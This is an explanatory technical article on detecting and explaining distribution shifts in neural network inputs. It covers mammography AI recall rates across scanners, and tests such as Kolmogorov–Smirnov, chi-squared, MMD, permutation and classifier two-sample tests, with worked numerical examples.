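# Detecting and explaining shifts and anomalies in neural network inputs

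## What does an input monitor check, and what should it explain?

A neural network's accuracy on new inputs is reliable only while those inputs resemble the examples it learned from. An input monitor is software that checks this resemblance once the network is in use. It compares incoming inputs with reference data, a sample from training or validation that represents normal inputs, and raises an alarm when the two differ. The alarm goes to an operator, such as a pilot, clinician or engineer, who must decide how to respond. The tests that trigger alarms come mostly from statistics, and the methods for explaining an alarm's cause to the operator come mostly from explainable AI, the study of how to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people.

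### A change of scanner

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on past X-ray images from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service. The system marked 6.3% of women for recall, meaning further tests, when the images came from one manufacturer's older machine, and 10.9% when they came from the same manufacturer's newer machine. The team then ran the system on live images at two screening services, without letting it influence care. Its recall rates in the first weeks were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had chosen the system's threshold, the score above which it recommends recall, using images from 2016. The live images dated from 2023, and the team had to choose a new threshold.

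The opposite error can also occur. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to a commercial system's scores on Swiss screening data from three makes of machine. The system flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images, and on the Philips machines it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found.

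Part of the reason is that, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, AI companies design their products for images that the mammography machine has already processed for human viewing, with noise reduction, sharper edges and adjusted contrast. Different processing produces different pixel values for the same breast. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or a software update can arrive at any time, often outside the AI manufacturer's control. On scanners new to their network, the network still ranked cancers above healthy images about as well as before, but its scores as a whole had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. This upset the balance between sensitivity (the share of cancers the system catches) and specificity (the share of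 healthy cases it clears).

An ordinary program stops when it receives text in place of a number, but a network built for mammograms performs the same arithmetic on any image of the right size and produces no error message. This is why Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently".

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor alarm

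A network that sorts inputs into classes does so in stages. Its earlier layers turn the input x into a list of numbers z, the features, which respond to patterns such as edges or textures. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, Wz + b, where W holds the weights and b a fixed offset per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes and logits r and s, the first class receives

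e^r / (e^r + e^s).

Logits of 2 and 0 give softmax outputs of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of −8 and −10, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. It has no output for "neither", and a network that has found little evidence for any class can produce the same outputs as one that has found plenty. The largest softmax output may therefore not fall when the inputs become strange, although engineers tend to read it as the network's confidence.

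*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a network can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits keep growing, so for almost any starting input the confidence tends to 100%. However, pixel values have a fixed range, and the paper notes that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that such scaled-up inputs are a poor guide to high-dimensional data,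 where a deep network can filter out whatever lacks the features relevant to its task.

Measurements are mixed too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the networks remained overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and that their confidence was closer to their accuracy on shifted ones. But findings from web photographs carried over poorly to four biomedical datasets. A hospital therefore cannot assume that confidence will drop when accuracy does, and needs a separate comparison with reference data. The numbers compared, which may be the raw inputs, the features or the softmax outputs, are the test's representation of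 the input.

### What can change

A distribution shift, or simply a shift, is a change in the probability distribution that the data come from. Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

and the usual names for shifts follow from which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The pixels showing a pedestrian are different at night, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

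Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients also differed in age, so this is not pure label shift, which is rare in practice.

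Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes hospitals in an international project that apply slightly different grading scales, so that one image would receive two different labels.

An input monitor has access to X but rarely to Y, which limits the shifts it can detect. Label shift usually changes the inputs too, since a clinic with more cancer cases produces more images of tumours. Concept shift on its own does not change P(X), so no comparison of inputs can reveal it.

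A new scanner fits none of the three definitions neatly. Castro and his co-authors treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy. A change in the patients alters the anatomy, while a change of scanner, which they call acquisition shift, alters how anatomy turns into pixels and may therefore also change what a given pattern of pixels means. Both change P(X), and a test on the images may raise the same alarm for either, but the repairs differ. A network that has learned from enough older patients may need no repair when more of them arrive, whereas a new scanner may call for adjusted images or a new threshold. Hospital records will not always show what changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* argues that clinics may not routinely record image quality or patients' other illnesses, so shifts in them could go unnoticed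 unless the monitor tests the images themselves.

### A batch, a single input, a stream

Monitoring covers three tasks. In the first, the monitor takes a batch of inputs, such as last week's mammograms, and runs a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The result applies to the batch as a whole. For example, if a screening service's patients have become ten years older on average, the batch may show a clear shift even though no individual image is unusual.

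Judging one input is a different problem, because one image has no distribution to compare. The monitor scores how unusual the input is compared with the reference data, and an input with a high score is an anomaly. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software library for both tasks, warns that a batch can pass its test while containing a handful of anomalies, too few to change the overall result. A related term, out-of-distribution (OOD) input, means an input that comes from a different distribution than the reference data. Some OOD inputs are hard to detect because they don't look unusual to the network.

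Safety engineers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system should work. In an example from Hodge et al., a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the ODD even if few training images show it. A monitor based only on the reference data may flag both signs and give the operator no way to tell which one is outside the ODD.

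In the third task, the inputs form a stream, and the monitor must also determine when a change began. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes two practical difficulties, that data arrive fast and that they cannot all be stored. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) classifies changes by how they unfold over time. A change is abrupt if a hospital replaces its scanner overnight and gradual if the old and new machines run side by side for some months. A slowly ageing sensor causes incremental change, and the seasons bring back earlier conditions.

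### False alarms and missed shifts

Every batch differs a little from the reference data by chance, so a monitor needs a rule for how much difference is too much. Suppose 10% of reference images are darker than some fixed level, and 18 of the next 100 images are. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces 18 or more dark images in about 1% of batches. This probability, 0.01, is the p-value. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed, not the probability that nothing has changed.

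A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will do so here when a batch has 16 or more dark images. Even when nothing has changed, 4% of batches will cause false alarms. With a batch every hour, that is about one false alarm a day.

Power is the probability that the test detects a real shift. If the true share of dark images has doubled to 20%, this monitor raises an alarm in 87% of batches. If the share has risen to only 12%, it raises an alarm in 14% of batches, so when batches are small, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence against a small shift. A monitor with large batches can raise alarms about shifts too small for most operators to care about. With a million images, for example, a rise from 10% to 10.1% would typically yield a p-value below 0.001. Many real shifts also do not reduce the network's accuracy.

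### Kinds of explanation

An operator can do little with a p-value alone. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) argues that when critical equipment malfunctions, more precise information about the change can help the person in charge limit the damage.

An attribution divides a number, such as an anomaly score, among input features or other causes. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders in which one could add it. Take an image that is both unusually bright and unusually sharp. Let v(b, s) be its anomaly score, v(b) the score when only the brightness keeps its actual value and the sharpness is set to a typical reference value, v(s) the reverse, and v(∅) the score when both are typical. The share of brightness is then

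φ(b) = ½ [v(b) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(b, s) − v(s)],

and the share of sharpness follows by exchanging b and s. If the four scores are v(∅) = 1, v(b) = 3, v(s) = 2 and v(b, s) = 8, brightness receives ½(2) + ½(6) = 4 and sharpness ½(1) + ½(5) = 3. Together they account for the whole rise from 1 to 8. The result depends on what one takes as typical, and a different choice of reference values can change the shares.

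A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different verdict. If the alarm threshold in this example is 5, the same image with typical brightness would have scored 2 and passed. Correcting the brightness lowers the score by 6, more than brightness's Shapley value of 4, because the two properties reinforce each other. A Shapley value can therefore mislead an operator who uses it to predict the effect of a repair.

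Explanation by example shows actual inputs. Rabanser and his co-authors train a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell reference data from new data, and then display the images it most confidently identifies as new. The operator has to work out what these images have in common. A description in words states it directly, for instance "the new images are sharper, and all come from room 2". Descriptions are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing, because a plausible sentence may not match what the detector responded to. One of the four principles for explainable AI from the US standards agency NIST (2021) is that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced the output.

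### What the operator wants to know

Someone who receives an alarm may want to know what changed, why the monitor flagged this particular input, or whether the network's output can still be trusted. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Examples or a description in words may show what changed between two sets of data. Attributions and counterfactuals can help explain why one input received its anomaly score. Neither kind of explanation gives direct information about the network's errors.

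The mammography studies show that a correct explanation of a shift may not tell a radiologist whether to keep using the system. "The scanner is new" would have been correct in both studies, but the remedies were not equally effective. Roschewitz and her co-authors could largely restore the intended balance of sensitivity and specificity on new scanners by realigning the scores, without any new diagnoses. Blum and his co-authors also gave each machine its own threshold, but sensitivity on the Philips images rose only from 65.7% to 77.1%, and they raise the possibility of withdrawing the AI from certain devices. The Philips figures are uncertain because they are based on 35 cancers.

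Regulators and standards bodies treat input monitoring and explainability as connected. One of NIST's four principles of explainable AI is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, places input monitoring under explainability.

The right explanation also depends on who will use it. *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (Nextgov, 2020) cites a statement by NIST engineer Jonathon Phillips that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with a different background. An engineer deciding whether to retrain a network can spend a day studying feature distributions and wants to know which machine the change came from and when it started. A clinician looking at one patient's image needs to know whether to disregard the score beside it. A pilot on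 final approach may have only a few seconds to learn that the runway camera is unreliable and switch to another way of landing.

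## How can a statistical test show that a batch of inputs has changed?

Every two-sample test computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ, and converts it into a p-value. If the p-value is below the significance level α, often 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. Tests differ in their statistic and in the method for working out which values chance alone would produce.

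### One feature at a time

Take a single number per image, such as its mean brightness. Let F(z) be the share of reference images with brightness z or less, and G(z) the same share among the new images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative curves:

D = max |F(z) − G(z)|, over all values z.

Stretching the brightness scale would move both curves sideways without changing the gaps between them. The gaps that chance produces therefore depend on the sample sizes n and m, but not on the shape of the distribution. If nothing has changed and the samples are reasonably large, D exceeds

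√(½ ln(2/α)) × √((n + m) / nm)

with a probability of about α. With 1,000 reference images and 200 new ones, the second factor is 0.0775. The first is 1.358 for α = 5%, so the threshold is about 0.105. Suppose the largest gap is 0.12, because 50% of the reference images but 62% of the new ones fall below some level of brightness. The test then rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of 0.016.

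Monitors usually track several features. Suppose there are 32, the number to which Rabanser and colleagues reduced their images in several experiments, and each has its own KS test at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the probability that at least one test rejects is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives each test a level of 0.16%. This raises the threshold to about 0.147, so a gap of 0.12 is no longer significant unless the new batch has at least about 330 images.

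The correction is valid however the features depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It is stricter than necessary when many features carry the same information. DataEval also offers a false discovery rate correction, which limits the proportion of false positives among the flagged features. Its guide recommends this correction for finding which features have shifted.

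The KS test is most sensitive to shifts in the middle of a distribution, where the cumulative curves are steepest. The same guide suggests alternatives for other changes. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the curves over all values, so it is better at finding small differences spread over the whole range, such as those from a slowly ageing sensor. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails, which helps it detect rare extremes of lighting or weather, though it may also react to noise there that does not affect the network. The Mann–Whitney test uses only ranks, so outliers have little effect on it, but it misses a sensor whose readings spread out around an unchanged median.

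For categories, such as the class that a network predicts, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. One sets up a table with a row for each sample and a column for each category, and compares the observed counts O with the counts E that equal proportions would give:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose a network recommends recall for 100 of 1,000 reference images and 30 of 200 new ones. The overall recall rate is 130 out of 1,200, so equal proportions would give 21.7 recalls among the new images. The four counts (recall and no recall in each batch) each differ from their expected values by 8.3, which gives X² = 4.3. If the proportions are equal, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of categories. For two categories the 5% threshold is 3.84, so the test rejects equal proportions, with a p-value of 0.04. The approximation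 is poor when expected counts are very small, which can happen with rare classes.

### Comparing whole inputs

Tests that check one feature at a time miss changes in how features depend on one another. Suppose half of the reference images are bright and half are sharp, independently, so a quarter are both. In the new batch, every bright image is sharp and every dark one is blurred. Half the images are still bright and half are still sharp, so no test on either feature alone can detect the change. DataEval's example is a sensor whose noise was independent across channels but has become correlated.

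The best-known test on whole inputs is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It rests on the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. MMD is the largest difference between the two averages that any function in a restricted set of smooth functions produces, and a kernel determines which functions count as smooth. The restriction is needed because a sufficiently irregular function can separate any two finite sets of points, even when both come from the same distribution.

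A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Each distribution has a mean embedding μ, the average of the functions k(x, ·) over its inputs x. The largest difference in averages that any function within the limit can achieve is the distance between the two embeddings. Squaring this distance gives

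MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

The inner product of k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is simply k(x, y), so each term is an average similarity:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. In words, MMD² is the similarity within the reference data plus the similarity within the new data, minus twice the similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Some kernels are less discerning. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

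To estimate MMD² from n reference inputs and m new ones, one averages over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/n(n−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/m(m−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/nm] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out pairs that match an input with itself, because their similarity is always 1 and would inflate the result. Without them the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it can be negative. For example, with reference values 0 and 1, new values 2 and 3, and σ = 1, the similarity within each set is 0.607 and the average similarity between the sets is 0.222. The estimate is then 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

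### The permutation test

An MMD of 0.77 is large if chance would rarely produce a value that high, and how often it would depends on the distribution of the data. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the labels "reference" and "new" among the values and recomputing MMD. If nothing has changed, every assignment of the labels was equally likely. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be split into two pairs in three ways. The observed split, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, gives 0.77. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives −0.12, and pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives −0.64. Only the observed split gives a value as high as 0.77, so the p-value is 1/3. Two pairs of values can never give a smaller p-value, however far apart the pairs are.

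Real batches can be split in too many ways to try them all, but a random selection of splits is enough. If b of B random splits give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where the extra 1 counts the observed split itself. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) stresses that the false-alarm rate is at most α for any statistic, any sample size and any number of random splits.

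The guarantee requires independent inputs. Suppose a batch of 200 mammograms consists of four views each of 50 women. Images of the same woman resemble each other, so the batch may contain little more information than 50 independent images would. Shuffling individual images therefore produces too many false alarms, a problem avoided by keeping each patient's images together when shuffling. The formula for the KS threshold also assumes independence, and it gives 0.197 for 50 new images, compared with 0.105 for 200.

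MMD is also slow on large batches. It compares every input with every other, so ten times as many images take a hundred times as long, and each shuffle requires a new sum. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) modifies the statistic so that it needs no shuffling, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) keeps the shuffling and saves time with the Nyström method, which approximates the full set of similarities from a subset of the data.

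### Why a distance alone is not a test

Some monitoring tools report a distance between the reference data and the new data, without a p-value. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F(z) − G(z)| dz.

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance the reference values must move to become the new values. If every image becomes 5 grey levels brighter, W is 5. An engineer can interpret this number directly, but it depends on the units. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the same change gives a W of about 0.02.

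The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, divides a feature's range into bins. If bin i holds a share eᵢ of the reference data and aᵢ of the new data, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

A common rule of thumb for the population stability index (PSI) treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. With just two bins, dark and not dark, a rise in the share of dark images from 10% to 20% gives a PSI of 0.08. Under this rule, the batch counts as stable even though its share of dark images has doubled.

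To use either distance as a test, we need to know how large it gets by chance, which depends on sample size. Two samples of 100 values from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1, have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.18. For two samples of 10,000, the average is about 0.018. A distance of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in the smaller samples but strong evidence of a shift in the larger ones. The PSI rule is unreliable because it uses the same thresholds for every sample size. With ten equally filled bins and 1,000 reference values, chance pushes the PSI above 0.1 in about 5% of batches of 200 new values and in more than 40% of batches of 100. With 10,000 values on each side, a PSI of 0.005 would be significant at the 5% level but too small for the rule to flag.

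*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that MMD² values are not comparable across kernels, so it compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests. A permutation test is also valid with the Wasserstein distance or the PSI as its statistic.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

A domain classifier, trained to tell reference inputs from new ones, also provides a test. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the reference inputs 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the held-out remainder. If nothing has changed, the classifier has a ½ chance of labeling each held-out item correctly, so its accuracy on N held-out items has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√N).

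Suppose the classifier reaches 53% accuracy on 2,000 held-out items, half from each source. The standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points, so the result is 2.7 standard deviations above chance and the p-value is about 0.004. This is strong evidence that the batch has changed, even though the classifier would be almost useless for deciding where any one image came from. Equal numbers from each source matter because, with 1,000 reference items and 200 new ones, a classifier that always answered "reference" would be right 83% of the time without having learned anything.

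The drawback is that data used to train the classifier cannot be used for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula for the test's power in terms of the classifier's true accuracy and the number of held-out items. At a true accuracy of 53%, a test at the 5% level has a power of 85% with 2,000 held-out items, 38% with 500 and 21% with 200. Holding out more data leaves less for training, and a poorly trained classifier may not reach 53%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that tests of this kind are unsuitable for small datasets.

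Accuracy also discards information, since it counts a confident correct answer the same as an uncertain correct one. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu et al., 2020) shows that the accuracy test is a form of MMD whose kernel records only which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. Comparing the classifier's average score on the two samples keeps more information and usually gave higher power in the paper's experiments. The accuracy test does have theoretical support in at least one simple case. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas and Wasserman, 2016) proves that, for two Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, the power of a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy improves at the best possible rate.

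### Why high dimensions reduce power

An MMD test needs no training data, but it loses power when inputs have many dimensions. For example, two Gaussian distributions might have variance 1 in every dimension and means that differ by 1 in a single dimension. With only that dimension, the squared distance between two points averages 2 when they come from the same distribution and 3 when they come from different ones. With 300 dimensions, the averages are 600 and 601, and individual squared distances vary around them with a standard deviation of about 49. A Gaussian kernel depends only on these distances, so the shift changes its values very little compared with their random variation.

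Some earlier experiments had suggested that kernel tests cope well with high dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue that this was partly because the simulated shifts grew with the dimension. If the means differ by 1 in every dimension, each added dimension provides more evidence of the shift, making it easier to detect. Reddi and colleagues instead held constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. In their simulations with shifted means, power then fell as the dimension rose, whatever the bandwidth. The usual bandwidth, the median distance between all pairs of points, worked best for Gaussian data but not for another distribution they tried.

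Knowing the direction of a shift in the input space in advance would help a test detect it, but the direction is hard to learn from few data. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) simulated a weak shift spread over many dimensions, with a sample size of 40. A test given the direction had a power of about 92%. A test that learned the direction from part of the data had a power of 34% in 20 dimensions, 12% in 100 and 7% in 300, the last barely above its false-alarm rate of 4% to 5%.

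Without assumptions about how two distributions differ, no test can guarantee detecting the difference from a fixed number of samples. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment. Suppose Q picks images at random, with replacement, from a fixed collection of 40,000 drawn from P, and each new batch contains 200 images from Q. Q differs from P because it can produce only those 40,000 images. But more than half of all batches contain no image twice, and such a batch looks exactly like 200 fresh images from P. A test is more powerful when its assumptions suit the shifts that occur in practice.

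### Learning and combining kernels

Liu and colleagues let a neural network learn which differences matter. Their deep kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the network extracts from x, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The small constant ε ensures that, given enough data, the test can detect any difference even if training goes badly. Training maximises MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which for large samples amounts to maximising the test's power. The division is needed because a kernel that increases MMD² may increase the standard deviation just as much.

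The data used to train the kernel must be separate from the data used for the test. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a kernel chosen on the test data will overfit, so the test will report a change far too often when there is none. Liu and colleagues therefore split each sample in two, train on one part and run the permutation test on the other. With 400 real handwritten digits and 400 from an image generator, the deep kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of trials. A Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth detected it in 36%, and a test based on classifier accuracy in 65%. With 3,000 samples of particle-physics data, which had only four features, the gain over the Gaussian kernel was small, 40% against 38%.

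A harder comparison is between CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a new sample of the same kind that other researchers collected later. Image classifiers are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, but its creators found no significant difference between the two sets of images using a classifier test. Biggs and colleagues gathered results for 13 tests on this pair at the 5% significance level, running some of the tests themselves.

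| Test | Data available for the test itself | Power |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE (soft maximum over many kernels) | all 2,021 images per set | 94% |
| MMDAgg (a separate test for each kernel) | all | 88% |
| Deep kernel of Liu and colleagues | about half | 74% |
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | all | 68% |
| Classifier, average score | about half | 53% |
| Classifier, accuracy | about half | 45% |
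| Gaussian kernel, optimised bandwidth | about half | 32% |

The Gaussian kernel did much better with a rough choice of bandwidth and all the data than with an optimised bandwidth and half the data. MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg avoid splitting altogether. Instead of searching for one good kernel, they use many at once, with a range of bandwidths. MMDAgg runs a test for each kernel and adjusts the thresholds so that the overall false-alarm rate remains α. MMD-FUSE combines the results for r kernels into a single statistic,

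(1/λ) ln[(1/r) Σ exp(λ MMD²ₖ / √Nₖ)],

where Nₖ puts the kernels on a common scale. This is a soft maximum: the larger λ is, the more the kernel with the largest value dominates. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), which extends the method to kernels computed on quantum hardware or simulations of it, explains why the ordinary maximum would not do. It rises with every kernel added, relevant or not, and the same happens in the shuffled data, so a real shift stands out less.

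MMD-FUSE can set its bandwidths, or train a feature extractor, on the same data it tests. This does not raise the false alarm rate as long as these choices don't depend on which inputs are new. Shuffling the "old" and "new" labels then leaves the kernels unchanged, so the permutation guarantee still holds. But on photographs of galaxies, the deep kernel overtook MMD-FUSE as the number of images grew, presumably because there was enough data to train it.

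Recent papers propose other ways to increase power. *A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2026) uses additional unlabelled data and needs no permutations. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) adapts an idea from image generators, blending each reference input with each new input and adding noise. If nothing has changed, a blend of three parts reference to one part new has the same distribution as a blend of one part reference to three parts new. The test measures the difference between two such mirrored blends and sets its threshold by permutation. It requires no training, and in the paper's experiments it matched or outperformed the best kernel tests.

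### When the sample is very large

Even a trivial shift yields a small p-value when the batch is very large. In the KS test, the significance threshold for two samples of n values each shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and with a million values in each sample it is 0.0019. If the mean of a normally distributed feature moves by one hundredth of a standard deviation, the largest gap between the cumulative curves is about 0.004, and the p-value will typically be below one in 100,000. The p-value is correct, but it measures the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. An estimate of size, such as the KS gap or the Wasserstein distance, is therefore a useful addition to any significant result.

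One of DataEval's detectors trains a network to compress and rebuild reference images, then tests whether the average rebuilding error is higher on new images. The test's formula treats any batch of more than 75 images as if it had exactly 75, which limits the test's statistical power. However large the batch, the average error has to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations before the detector raises an alarm. The cap is simple, but this minimum may not suit every application.

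A more principled remedy is to change the null hypothesis. Two large batches of real images hardly ever have exactly the same distribution, so an engineer could instead state how large a difference is tolerable. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a kernel test of whether two datasets are close enough rather than identical. Equivalence tests go further by assuming that the difference exceeds the tolerated margin and rejecting that assumption only if the data show otherwise. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) uses an equivalence test based on MMD to decide whether to merge two datasets. In an input monitor, such a test would prevent a small batch from passing merely because it contained too little data to reveal a shift. The margin is still difficult to choose, because an MMD of 0.05 has no obvious meaning for a radiologist,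 and a small change in the inputs can affect a network more than a large one.

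## What should be tested when the inputs are images or text?

The tests described so far worked on convenient numbers such as brightness or sharpness. A real monitor receives a photograph or a sentence, so an engineer has to choose which numbers to extract from it. A poor choice can leave even a good test with no power to detect a shift.

### Why not the pixels or words themselves?

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers. If a monitor runs a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction, using 1,000 reference images and 200 new ones, the largest gap between the cumulative curves must exceed about 0.19 to be significant, compared with 0.147 for 32 features. Few changes in content affect a single pixel that much. A cat can appear anywhere in the picture and in many colours, so if all the cats disappeared from a batch, the distribution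 at any one pixel would hardly change. An MMD test on all the pixels together avoids the correction but loses power because of the high dimension.

Testing word counts is no easier, because most counts are zero in most texts, and two people can ask for the same thing without sharing a word ("shorten this letter", "make my email briefer").

### Ways to shorten the input

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the reference images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. An image's positions along the first few directions become its representation. For CIFAR-10, the first 32 directions retain about 80% of the variance.

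PCA can only form weighted sums of pixels. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder φ, which compresses the image x, and a decoder ψ, which rebuilds it. Training minimises the average of ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², and the test then uses the compressed version φ(x).

Engineers can also take features from a network already trained on other images. Some of these networks are self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for example by learning to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image. The option that takes the least computation is to use the monitored network's own output, which is already available and has only one number per class.

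### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola give the theoretical case for testing outputs in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). They imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the network diagnoses it in about 0.1% of new patients. In January it diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients, and because the network is the same, the distribution of its inputs must have changed.

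Under label shift, the images within each class look the same as before, so the network makes each kind of error at the same rate. If q(y) is the new share of true class y, the new share of predictions ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over all classes y.

The probabilities p(ŷ|y) form the network's confusion matrix, which an engineer can estimate from labelled validation data. Suppose the network detects 80% of pneumonia cases, wrongly reports pneumonia in 0.02% of other patients, and reports it in 5% of all patients in January. Then the true share q of patients with pneumonia that month satisfies 0.05 = 0.8q + 0.0002(1 − q), which gives q ≈ 6.2%.

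Solving for q requires an invertible confusion matrix, which means that different class proportions always lead to different proportions of predictions. With two classes, this fails only if the network predicts pneumonia equally often for sick and healthy patients. With three classes, it can fail even if the network recognises one class perfectly, for example if it identifies every healthy breast but guesses between "benign" and "malignant" for every lump. Ten benign and ten malignant lumps then produce ten predictions of each kind on average, and so do two benign and 18 malignant ones.

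Lipton and his co-authors prove that under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes exactly when the class proportions do, provided that the network's confusion matrix is invertible and every class in the new data also occurs in the training data. A two-sample test on the predictions is then enough to detect the shift. They call this black-box shift detection because it needs no access to the inside of the network. It works even if the network is inaccurate, although it needs more data when the matrix is close to non-invertible.

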